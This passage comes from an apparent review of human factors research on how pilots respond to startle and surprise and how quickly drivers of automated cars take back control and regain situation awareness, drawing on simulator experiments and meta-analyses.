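Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they usually know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three abnormal events from their regular training, once in the familiar way and once unexpectedly. In the familiar form, the pilots responded appropriately and similarly to one another. When the events were unexpected, their responses were slower and less appropriate, and they varied greatly from pilot to pilot. This suggests that routine training teaches pilots the response but gives them little practice in recognising when to use it.

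The study did not check whether the unexpected events surprised the pilots, but Landman and colleagues did in their stall experiment. They recruited 20 airline pilots with an average of almost 7,000 flight hours, briefed them on stall recovery and had them practise on eight different upsets. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not, and half faced the unexpected one first. A strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator secretly adjusted the trim, a setting that holds the controls in position, so that the nose tended to rise.

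For the expected stall, the researchers told the pilots when it would happen. For the unexpected one, they said that a new part of the experiment had begun, on illusions pilots can experience when climbing. They asked each pilot to start climbing at a landmark. About five seconds before he reached it, they asked him to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle levers, so that he looked away from the displays just as the stall began.

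| Result | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle well before moving the other controls | 11 of 20 pilots | 6 of 20 pilots |
| Began by pushing the nose down, before any strong roll or rudder input | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed soon enough and long enough to stop the stall warning and keep it from returning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
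| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Average altitude lost | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |

No pilot followed the procedure better when the stall was unexpected than when they expected it, and five of the 20 met three fewer of the four criteria. The largest drop was in pushing the nose down first, the step that does most to end a stall. Several pilots corrected the roll before pushing the nose down or at the same time.

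The extra two seconds are less informative because the pilots had been looking at the sickness scale. Landman and colleagues warn that this distraction probably influenced the timings and the altitude loss. The distraction is less likely to explain the wrong order of actions, which came after the pilots had begun to respond.

The pilots' ratings suggest that surprise was the main cause of their difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 10, average surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 and startle from 1.2 to 4.3. Anxiety did not rise significantly, and heart rate rose by about 14 beats a minute in both conditions. One pilot reported that his mental image of the task had been different and that he "had to switch", which is close to what the model predicts. Startle also rose, so it may have contributed.

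The pilots recovered from every stall, surprised or not. Many had also missed steps of the procedure when they knew exactly what to expect, which suggests that a briefing and a short practice session hadn't made them fully proficient. Landman and colleagues leave open whether full proficiency would protect pilots from the effect of surprise.

These results may not conflict with the null result for surprise that Chen and colleagues found nine years later, because the two studies tested different things. Landman and colleagues compared the same event with and without warning. Chen and colleagues tested whether, within a given scenario, pilots who reported more surprise also did worse on the number task. Surprise varied mainly between scenarios, and their analysis removed those differences. When they compared the scenarios themselves, pilots were slower in the more surprising ones, but this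 is weak evidence because there were only eight scenarios, which differed in many other ways. Chen and colleagues also suspect that their events were too easy to explain, so the pilots had little reframing to do.

### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge expected people who only watch automation to lose their manual skill and knowledge of the process. Casner, Geven and Recker (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and non-routine scenarios with different amounts of automation, while the researchers graded them and asked what they were thinking about.

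The pilots had kept most of their skill at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. The researchers concluded that keeping such skills may depend on how actively pilots follow what the automation is doing. The link is a correlation in a small group, so it's also possible that less able pilots let their minds wander more.

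This fits half of Bainbridge's argument better than the other half. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), however, concluded from their study of airline pilots that automation does erode fine-motor flying skills. The two findings may be compatible, since a pilot can fly less smoothly than before and still fly acceptably. We can't learn much from either about skills that a pilot never acquired, and the co-pilots of flight 447 had no training in flying by hand at cruise altitude.

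Losing mental skills matters more in a takeover than it might appear, because a pilot who can hold the aircraft level but doesn't know where it is, or which instrument to believe, will look competent until something else goes wrong.

### What training changes

If surprise is a problem of recognition, repeating a known exercise should help little. Landman compared two ways of practising how to control an aircraft whose engines push unequally. Ten pilots practised in varied conditions and in a mixed order, with little information beforehand. Another ten practised the same responses in constant conditions, one type of exercise at a time, and always knew what would happen and what to do. Both groups then faced a new problem where this skill would help. The pilots who had trained unpredictably were more likely to apply it, and more of them landed successfully.

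The groups did not differ significantly in the control tests. Unpredictable practice therefore seems to have made one skill easier to use in a new setting, without making the pilots better at flying or less easily surprised in general. With ten pilots in each group, however, the study could have missed a modest general benefit.

Pilots can't practise every kind of emergency, so researchers and airlines have also looked for a routine that would help in any of them. In 2018 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation regulator, published a report by Field and colleagues on managing the startle effect. Current methods share the idea that a startled pilot should calm down and look around before acting.

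Landman tested a four-step checklist: relax, call out the basic flight readings, outline the problem and make a plan. Twelve pilots trained with it and twelve without it, then all flew four startling and surprising scenarios. The checklist made pilots' immediate responses worse because they tended to start it when they should have been flying the aircraft. Their later decisions were better, as they planned further ahead and acted earlier on what they expected. Landman concluded that such a checklist can help if it's simple and pilots practise when to start it.

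One airline taught pilots a simpler method, which was to turn their head slowly from the side window across the instruments to the other pilot when they felt overwhelmed. This was meant to prevent hasty actions, give them an overview and bring the two pilots back into contact. Landman evaluated the method during the airline's regular simulator training. Very few pilots used it in the scenario that followed, and their comments were unfavourable. Because they had much less explanation and practice than the pilots who learned the checklist, the trial is better evidence of how hard such a method is to introduce than of whether it would work.

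*Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2024) reports what airline pilots thought of such a method. Their answers can help instructors decide how to teach it, but can't show whether it helps pilots handle emergencies better. Mike Gillen, a Boeing 737 captain at United Airlines, surveyed pilots about their own skills during a startling event and then assessed professional pilots in one low-altitude and one high-altitude scenario. *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) reports Gillen's view that targeted training could improve how crews respond at the start of an emergency, when a wrong first decision often delays recovery.

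European and American rules already call for startle and surprise in training on how to prevent and recover from upsets. The trials provide fairly good evidence for making scenarios varied and unpredictable. The evidence for any particular calming routine is much weaker, and a routine that delays the first correct input could do harm when a pilot has only a few seconds to respond.

### From the simulator to the cockpit

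Volunteers in a simulator know that something is likely to go wrong and that nobody will be hurt, so researchers may measure smaller effects than a real emergency would cause. Even the lightning strike in the experiment by Chen and colleagues scored only a little above the middle of the startle scale, and they think real emergencies startle pilots more. Landman and colleagues needed a false story, a misleading questionnaire and a distraction to surprise their pilots. Those pilots had also practised stall recovery only minutes earlier, while a pilot on an ordinary flight may have last practised it months ago.

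Some features of the experiments, however, would tend to make pilots perform worse than they would in ordinary flight. The distraction lengthened response times. In several of the studies, pilots flew an unfamiliar aircraft, often without a colleague who might have noticed the error. Some said that the apparent start of a new phase of the experiment had taken them out of "performance mode", although the same could also happen to a pilot several hours into a quiet cruise. Failing to follow a procedure exactly also does not necessarily mean losing the aircraft, as the small difference in altitude loss shows.

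In normal operations, surprises seem to be common and mostly harmless. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle and surprise effects in the aviation context* cites a count of US incident reports from 1994 to 2013, in which 902 mentioned surprise and 134 mentioned startle. Pilots file these reports voluntarily, so the counts can't be used to calculate a rate, and they exclude anyone who did not survive.

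The simulator results for startle are probably a minimum, and designers could allow for startle by adding some margin to the time budget. That doesn't work for surprise, because the delay depends on how hard the situation is to explain. The pilots in the stall experiment had an unmistakable warning and the right frame fresh in memory, so they could switch to it within seconds. Flight 447's crew had contradictory signals and no recent practice with a stall at that height. Designers can't estimate how long such a crew needs by scaling up the experiment's two-second delay, and no experimenter has yet made a simulated emergency as confusing as that one.

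Landman recommends first testing the promising methods in airlines' own training simulators, then looking back at how pilots with that training handled real events. The second step could take many years to give an answer, because real events that go badly are rare.

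## How quickly drivers take back the controls

Emergencies that really surprise a pilot are rare, but a car with conditional automation would routinely hand back control at roadworks, at motorway exits or where the lane markings end. Anyone with a driving licence can also take part in an experiment on these handovers. Researchers have therefore measured drivers' takeover times in well over a hundred experiments, most of them variations on a single design.

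### One experiment, step by step

In *Highly automated driving* (2025), Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues used a demanding version of this design. Their participants, aged 20 to 60, sat at a steering wheel and pedals in front of three large screens. In a practice drive, they switched the automation on and off twice. In the main drive, each participant drove by hand for a minute and then switched on the automation. After another minute, a text began to scroll on a small screen to the side, and the participant read it for about six minutes while the car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h.

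Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle in front moved into the left lane, revealing a stationary vehicle about 240 metres ahead. The takeover request came at that moment, as a sound and an alert on the side screen, with a time budget of eight seconds. Two cars were coming up in the left lane at 120 km/h. The participant could pull out between them, slow down and pull out behind the second one, or brake to a stop.

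A simulator records every movement of the wheel and pedals, so researchers can work out the takeover time afterwards. Many use the steering and braking thresholds given earlier, but some count any input at all and others count a button press, so figures from different laboratories are only roughly comparable. The distracting task also varies between studies, and may be reading, watching a film or doing a memory exercise.

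Schnebelen and colleagues analysed 113 drivers, of whom 50 hit something, usually the first of the two fast cars. Of the other 63, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and went behind both cars, and 22 went between them. The researchers had chosen a situation that split drivers into roughly equal groups in an earlier study, so the collision rate does not estimate what would happen on a motorway. The first fast car entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the request. Drivers in published experiments take almost three seconds on average to steer or brake, so someone who reached for the wheel before looking in the mirror could easily have failed to see it.

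Within those few seconds, drivers usually look at the road first, then touch the wheel, then steer or brake. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, tested time budgets of 5 and 7 seconds in a moving simulator. Drivers first steered or braked after an average of 2.10 seconds with the shorter budget and 2.89 seconds with the longer one. A year later, Gold and Bengler reported that drivers with these budgets first looked at the road after 0.7 and 0.9 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5 and 1.8 seconds. Drivers with time to spare also check their mirrors before they steer.

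### What speeds drivers up and slows them down

Zhang and colleagues searched for all experiments on driver takeover time up to December 2018. Their 129 studies had 4,556 participants and yielded 520 mean takeover times, one for each group of drivers under each set of conditions. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had received a 60-second countdown. In another experiment, drivers only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds.

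The best evidence about causes comes from comparing two conditions within the same experiment, because the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time (seconds) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 | six or more |
| Holding a device in the hand before the request | +1.33 | six or more |
| Eyes closed before the request, instead of alert | +1.19 | five or fewer |
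| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 | five or fewer |
| Visual task with both hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 | six or more |
| Request that the driver can see coming | −0.54 | five or fewer |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 | six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 | six or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 | five or fewer |

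Drivers take longer to take over when they are holding a phone than when they are doing a similar task on a mounted screen, probably because they have to put the phone down and move both arms. At 30 metres per second, the car travels another 40 metres in the extra 1.33 seconds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices where takeovers can be urgent. They also see little benefit in making warnings more elaborate. A sound or a vibration works much better than a light, which a reading driver may not notice, but warnings that also indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers any faster.

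Participants with their eyes closed took only about a second longer to take over, but people who shut their eyes in an experiment are probably rarely in a deep sleep. A driver who is actually asleep could take far longer.

Tasks that occupied the driver's memory but not the eyes or hands had no significant effect on takeover time. Age had no clear effect either, although six experiments compared groups as far apart in age as 20 and 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may react more slowly but take over more promptly out of caution. This makes sense if takeover time depends largely on how quickly drivers think they need to act.

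Drivers also take longer to take over when they are given more time. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 means. It predicted 2.15 seconds for a typical urgent takeover, in which the driver hears a warning while looking at a screen, and 3.43 seconds for the same takeover without urgency. The familiar average of 2.72 seconds mostly describes urgent takeovers, because 295 of the 520 means came from conditions that they classed as highly urgent, with a time budget of eight seconds or less or an instruction to react as fast as possible.

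### When nothing is urgent

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied takeovers without an emergency. In a simulator, 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 travelled on a motorway at 70 mph in normal traffic and received takeover requests every 30 to 45 seconds. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control, according to a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summary printed in Claims Journal. Drivers who had another task were slower, and their times varied more.

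The meta-analysis range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds covers group averages, while Eriksson and Stanton's range covers individual drivers. The driver who took 25.7 seconds might also have been faster with a stationary lorry ahead, since someone with no reason to hurry may finish reading, put the magazine away and adjust the seat. The typical difference is a fairer measure, and Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues put it at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, depending on what the drivers had been doing.

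Researchers therefore can't use emergency takeover times to decide how much notice drivers need at an ordinary motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton warn that a lead time as short as 7 seconds could make drivers swerve or brake harshly when there is no hazard, endangering the traffic around them.

### Why faster takeovers are not better ones

Drivers take over faster in urgent situations partly because they skip steps. When they have enough time, they first assess the situation, check the mirrors and settle into a driving position, but under pressure they go straight to the wheel or the brake. Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers with less time decide and react faster but generally worse. Several later experiments also found quick responses with dangerously hard braking or steering.

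Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined 51 experiments and found only weak evidence that giving drivers less time to take over reduces the quality of the takeover. They were more confident that distracting tasks reduce it, especially tasks that need the same resources as driving, such as reading, which uses the eyes.

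The evidence on time budgets is weak, perhaps partly because researchers don't agree on what a good takeover is. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators in the literature, including steering movements, lane position, heart rate and the driver's own opinion. Some experimenters score a takeover by how close in time the car came to a collision. A driver who brakes violently does well by that measure, even though the braking may endanger the passengers and the car behind. If one study counts hard braking as a success and another as a failure, the effects can cancel out when the results are averaged. Even so, Weaver and DeLucia did not find that the faster responses under short time budgets led to better takeovers, and they recommend giving drivers more time.

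Recent experiments also suggest that the speed and quality of a takeover depend on different things. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), 57 drivers each took over nine times and had seven seconds each time. The traffic and the difficulty of a memory task varied. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, but takeover quality depended more on spare capacity, the gap between what drivers felt able to do and what the situation demanded.

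Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, compared how drivers responded to a pedestrian and to a crash blocking the road, and had them do nothing else, hold a conversation or perform a memory task. The type of hazard affected how they handled the car more than the conversation or memory task did. Their manoeuvres took longer and varied more with the pedestrian than with the crash. This does not necessarily contradict Weaver and DeLucia, because talking and remembering probably interfere less with driving than reading does. Azimi and colleagues also tested cars that the driver must supervise throughout, so their drivers may have been better prepared to take over than someone reading behind the wheel.

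Drivers also differ in how well they take over. Schnebelen and colleagues tested their participants' attention and reasoning and tried to predict who would crash. The best predictor of success was spatial memory, followed by skill at tracking a moving target by hand and the distance driven each year. Drivers who were good at ignoring distractions were more likely to crash, possibly because they had concentrated so hard on the text. Their predictions were correct for 71% of the drivers, compared with 56% for guessing that everyone would succeed, so most of the difference between the two groups remains unexplained.

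### The slow tail

Designers have to accommodate the full range of response times, including the slowest, and not only the mean or median, as Stanton said in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

As an illustration, suppose that the takeover times of individual drivers have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and that they follow a lognormal distribution. This means that their logarithms follow the ordinary bell curve, while the times themselves can never be negative and have a long tail to the right. The mean and standard deviation fix the two parameters of the distribution:

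σ² = ln(1 + 2²/3²) ≈ 0.368, so σ ≈ 0.606

μ = ln 3 − σ²/2 ≈ 0.915

Half of the drivers take less than e^μ, which is 2.5 seconds. The slowest one in a hundred lie more than 2.326 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, so they take longer than

e^(μ + 2.326σ) ≈ 10.2 seconds

About one driver in a hundred needs more than 10 seconds to take over, more than three times the mean. If takeover times followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, only about one driver in 4,300 would take that long, and one in 15 would take over before the request, which is impossible.

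Drivers also need buffer time after their first input. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this buffer had to be at least four seconds to keep collisions below the researchers' chosen limit. To leave four seconds of a 10-second time budget, a driver has to make the first input within six seconds. In the illustration, about one driver in 14 would miss that deadline.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The standard deviation of 2 seconds is on the high side, since it is more often between 1 and 1.5 in published experiments with a mean of about 3 seconds. With 1.5, the slowest 1% of drivers would take about 8 seconds or more. The lognormal shape is also assumed. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted their 520 group means better than a bell curve did, but they had no data on individual drivers and asked researchers to start publishing such data. They also found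 that the mean and the standard deviation rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so whatever slows the average driver probably also makes the slowest drivers even slower.

Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe time budget from their data because accidents may be caused by drivers much slower than the 99th percentile. Experiments with a few dozen participants include hardly any such drivers.

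### Too little time and too much

A 2026 review by Liang and colleagues lists the time budgets researchers have tried. Six of the experiments tested more than one budget and report a mean takeover time for each.

| Speed (km/h) | Time budgets tested (seconds) | Mean takeover times (seconds) | Recommended budget (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (Gold and colleagues) | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | 7 or more |
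| 110 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 8 |
| 97 | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 7 |
| 72 | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 8 or more |
| 60 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 15 |

When drivers had more time, they used only a little of it before their first input. In the last experiment, adding twelve seconds to the time budget lengthened the takeover time by only one second, which left eleven more seconds for looking around and carrying out the manoeuvre.

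In five of the six experiments, the researchers recommended the longest time budget they tested. This suggests that they had not reached the point where more time stops helping, and that their recommendations depend partly on which budgets they tested. The most common choice has been 7 seconds, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers still had low situation awareness with that much time.

Liang and colleagues propose that the outcome of a takeover follows an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows and then gradually getting worse. Drivers who have less time than they need overreact or crash. With a longer budget, they can look around, understand the situation and steer smoothly. Beyond the peak, more time hardly makes the takeover safer, and it makes the journey less efficient.

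Nobody has measured this curve. Liang and colleagues drew it from the pattern of the studies they reviewed and set out the experiments needed to test it. The left side has fairly good support. The evidence for the right side is thinner, because their measure of outcome combines safety with comfort, and they expect the decline to come mostly from comfort and efficiency. Some drivers also seem to like a lot of notice; in one experiment, elderly people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Very early requests could be less safe if drivers took them for false alarms and ignored them, but how often that would happen is unknown.

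The peak probably also shifts with speed, since two researchers found that 7 seconds was suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Liang and colleagues want the car to predict how long the driver will take in the current situation, add a buffer and time the request accordingly, instead of using a fixed time budget. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals can already show fairly reliably whether a driver is physically ready. Measuring how occupied the driver's mind is, for example from heart rate, is much less reliable.

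One difficulty with the proposal is that drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so the car would have to predict a takeover time that depends partly on the time budget it is about to choose. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling takeover time, time budget and outcome together, but so far this is only a suggestion.

### On real roads

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Drivers in the others knew, like the pilots in simulators, that a crash couldn't hurt them, which may have made them slower to react than they would be on a road. Zhang and colleagues think that simulators probably show correctly whether something, such as a handheld phone, speeds up or slows down a takeover, even where the number of seconds is wrong. Takeover times in the more realistic simulators in their sample did not differ significantly from those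 in the simpler ones.

Takeover times measured in real cars are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than those measured in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with an overall mean of 1.14 seconds and means for individual manufacturers between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. The overall mean is much shorter than the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. Manufacturers usually collect such records from test drivers, whose job is to watch the road with their hands near the wheel. If these records also came from test drivers, they show how quickly an attentive professional can respond, but are of little use for estimating how quickly someone reading a magazine would.

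Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, studied people nearer to ordinary drivers. Thirty Volvo employees, none of them test drivers or involved in developing automated driving, drove in traffic on a public road around Gothenburg. The car seemed to drive itself, but a researcher was driving it from the back seat with a hidden wheel and pedals. Participants could read or use their phones. Four times, each after four to six minutes of automation, a tone and the display behind the wheel signalled that the autopilot was ending. Participants then had six seconds to take over by holding down two buttons on the wheel.

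When the request came, participants were looking at the road 37% of the time. One second later this had fallen to 8%, because most had looked at the display, where a shrinking bar showed how much time they had left. Over the six seconds they looked at the road about a third of the time, compared with about three quarters in normal driving. Their gaze returned to normal 15 seconds after the request, and no sooner on the fourth takeover than on the first.

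In the simulator experiments, drivers looked at the road within a second. In Pipkorn and colleagues' study, the message meant to bring drivers back to the road drew their eyes to the dashboard, so the design of the request seems to have changed the order of events. The researchers conclude that drivers may take over before they are aware of what is around them. Their study had no hazard in it, and all the participants worked for one carmaker, so it can't show how many would have crashed.

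### Volunteers who know what is coming

Everyone in these experiments knew that the car would ask them to take over. Drivers in the study by Eriksson and Stanton received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, and those in the 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues received one within a minute of each start. Most had practised beforehand, and in 92 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis the same people took part in several conditions. People take over about one second faster on their second attempt than on their first, so this practice probably shortened the average times. An owner of such a car might instead go weeks without a request and then receive one after an hour of reading.

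The averages also leave out some of the worst cases. A driver who never reacts has no takeover time, so researchers can't include that driver in the mean. Schnebelen and colleagues excluded five participants, some because of technical faults and others because they lost control, swerved onto the emergency lane or didn't respond to the request. The published means therefore probably understate how long drivers take to respond to their first request in ordinary use, but the experiments can't show by how much.

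## How long it takes to understand the situation again

Published takeover times end at the driver's first input, and most averages are under four seconds. Understanding the situation takes longer, and researchers time it by stopping a simulation and asking people what was happening, checking whether drivers look towards places where a danger might be hidden, or measuring how long the car keeps weaving. Their results range from about three seconds to more than half a minute, depending largely on what the person needs to know.

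### Why people lose track

Automation can reduce people's awareness of a task they are still supposed to be following. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had volunteers make navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules. The researchers varied how much of the decision the program made, from none to all. When the program failed, people took longer to decide after full automation than after working by hand. They had perceived the facts about as well but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from working a problem out to watching a program do it.

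Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on this question in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). With more automation, routine performance was better and workload was lighter, but situation awareness was poorer and performance was worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action. The pooled experiments are better evidence for Bainbridge's argument than accidents are.

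Drivers show a similar effect even when they are looking at the road. Merat and Jamson (2009), in *Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?*, had 39 people drive a simulated road by hand and supervise an automated car on a nearly identical one, with the order varied. Three times in each drive, the car in front braked hard, for example at a traffic light. A watchful driver had about three seconds to see each event coming. On average, people braked 0.4 seconds after the car in front when driving by hand and 1.9 seconds after it when supervising the automation. Lost awareness can't explain all of the extra 1.5 seconds, because the supervisors had to move their feet to the pedals and knew that an alarm would sound if the car couldn't cope.

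### Rebuilding a traffic scene from memory

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*) measured how long people need to build up a picture of the traffic from nothing. They showed 34 people, mostly young men at an engineering university, 24 animated videos of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat with mirrors. The viewer's car stayed in the middle lane at 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h), with four or six other cars around it.

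Each video lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and then went black. Participants placed cars on a plan of the road to show where the other cars had been when the video ended, and marked each one as slower than, as fast as or faster than their own car. They had no time limit.

Half of the participants saw a longer version of each scene and half a shorter one, both ending at the same moment, to separate the effect of viewing time from the difficulty of the scene. Those who saw the longer version counted the cars more accurately in 21 of the 24 scenes, placed them more accurately in 20, and judged their speeds more accurately in 23.

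| What participants had to know | Viewing time beyond which more time made no reliable difference |
|---|---|
| Which lane the cars were in | 3 seconds |
| How many cars there were | 7 seconds |
| Where the cars were | 12 seconds |
| Whether each car was slower or faster | None found; still improving at 20 seconds |

People take longest to judge the speed of other cars because they have to infer it from changes in position, so they need to find a car before they can follow it. The participants' eye movements fit this explanation. In the first few seconds, participants divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors, and later they looked mostly ahead.

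The result for speed probably depends on how small the speed differences were. The other cars were at most 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h) faster or slower than the viewer's, and a car closing in at 30 km/h would presumably be easier to notice. Even so, a driver changing lanes needs to know how fast a car is approaching as well as where it is, and at 28 metres per second the viewer's car covers 560 metres in 20 seconds.

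Lu and colleagues think their results may underestimate the time drivers need. Their participants were not drowsy, had no phone to put down, and knew they would have to reproduce the scene. They were also engineering students, who tend to have above-average spatial skills. However, the task may overestimate the time in one respect, because real drivers don't need to remember every car and can often ignore the ones behind.

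The participants were poor judges of their own awareness. Those who said they had too little time or found the task difficult did not reliably do worse than the others. In an earlier pilot study, seven people watched similar videos and pressed a key when they felt they could safely take over. They generally considered 12 seconds enough, but the earliest key press came after only 3 seconds, and people in the main experiment who had that long still made substantial errors about where the cars were. If the same is true on the road, asking drivers whether they are ready to take over will reveal little about whether they are.

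### A curve for recovering awareness

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017), in *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving*, turned these results into a formula. It describes awareness as rising quickly at first and then more and more slowly towards a ceiling:

S(t) = A · (E_max / E_req) · (1 − e^(−B · (E_max / E_req) · (t − t₁)))

S(t) is the driver's situation awareness at time t, and t₁ is the moment a warning calls the driver's attention back to the road. E_req is the visual effort needed to take in the whole scene at that moment, and E_max is the most visual effort the driver can make. A and B are constants that the researchers estimate from data, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

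At the moment of the warning (t = t₁), the expression in the large brackets is zero, so the driver has no awareness. As time passes, the expression approaches 1 and awareness approaches its ceiling, A · E_max / E_req. A busier scene requires more effort (a larger E_req), which lowers the ceiling and slows the approach to it. The formula assumes the scene stays equally complex while the driver learns it.

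Lu, Happee and de Winter tested the shape of the curve on one result of the video experiment, the error in the number of cars that participants placed, as a share of the true number. They fitted a separate curve for each level of traffic, with t now standing for viewing time in seconds:

error with four cars = 0.018 + 0.261 · e^(−0.8235t)

error with six cars = 0.072 + 0.148 · e^(−0.3280t)

The number that stands alone is the error that remains however long people look, 1.8% with four cars and 7.2% with six. The rest of the error shrinks at a rate set by the number in the exponent. Dividing 1 by that number gives the time constant, the time in which the shrinking part falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its earlier value:

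four cars: 1 / 0.8235 ≈ 1.2 seconds

six cars: 1 / 0.3280 ≈ 3.0 seconds

Two more cars therefore made the recovery about two and a half times slower. The curves give these errors:

| Viewing time | Error with four cars | Error with six cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 13% | 18% |
| 3 seconds | 4% | 13% |
| 7 seconds | 2% | 9% |
| 12 seconds | 2% | 7% |

When people count the cars around them, their error comes within one percentage point of its final value after about 4 seconds with four cars and 8 seconds with six. Many drivers in the takeover experiments had started steering or braking within 3 seconds, when a person surrounded by six cars would still miscount them by 13%, or almost one car.

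These numbers are less reliable than the formula makes them look. Each curve has three adjustable parameters but was fitted to only six viewing times. The two curves also don't follow the full model. If A and B are the same in both scenes, a recovery two and a half times slower should come with a ceiling two and a half times lower, but participants ended up with 98% accuracy for four cars and 93% for six. The data support the general shape of the curves and the finding that more traffic slows people down, but they don't establish the formula.

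The curves also describe the easiest thing to learn, the number of cars. A participant who missed one car and reported another that wasn't there would still have had a perfect score. A curve for relative speed would have to rise much more slowly, and 20 seconds of viewing were not enough to show where it levels off.

### Looking for hazards that have not appeared yet

A person watching a video only has to look, so researchers have also tested awareness in driving simulators. One method is to include latent hazards, such as a parked lorry that could hide a pedestrian. No one steps out, but a driver who understands the scene will look there in case someone does. This tests whether drivers foresee what might happen, without asking them to remember anything.

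*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) compared drivers who controlled the car throughout with drivers who resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. Before resuming control, the second group spent more than a minute on a task inside the car and were told not to look at the road. Drivers who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who had 4 seconds. Drivers resuming control needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as those who had driven throughout.

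Vlakveld and colleagues (2018) got even poorer results with a similar method. Their 50 participants played a computer game on a tablet during a 45-minute simulated drive and received a takeover request as they approached each of eight latent hazards. Those given 4 seconds before they had to drive looked at 29% of the hazards, and those given 6 seconds looked at 47%. The study had no group that drove by hand throughout, so it is hard to say how far below normal 47% is. But the extra two seconds made a large difference, so many drivers with 4 seconds probably missed hazards because they were still working out the scene.

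*The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers' situation awareness* (Tan and Zhang, 2022) suggests that drivers may need more than 8 seconds when the hazards move, as some hazards did in the experiment by Vlakveld and colleagues.

### With plenty of notice

A self-driving car can usually give its driver much more notice of an exit than of an unexpected obstacle. Tan and Zhang looked for the point at which extra notice stops helping. They ran their experiment online because of the pandemic. Thirty people played a puzzle game on their phones while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway, and each received 12 takeover requests, between 6 and 60 seconds before an exit. They pressed the space bar when they felt able to take over safely. The video then froze, and they answered 12 questions about their own car and two cars ahead of it, covering all three of Endsley's levels.

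Awareness improved with more notice and levelled off at between 16 and 30 seconds of notice. Participants spent less time than this looking. With 16 seconds' notice, they pressed the space bar after 11 seconds on average, and with 30 seconds' notice, after 17. They spent part of that time listening to the request, a spoken message of up to 6 seconds. The result is therefore broadly consistent with the 7 to 12 seconds that participants in the video experiment needed to learn the layout of the traffic.

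| Notice before the exit | Average time until takeover | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 64% |
| 16 seconds | 11.0 seconds | 84% |
| 30 seconds | 17.0 seconds | 75% |
| 60 seconds | 26.8 seconds | 67% |

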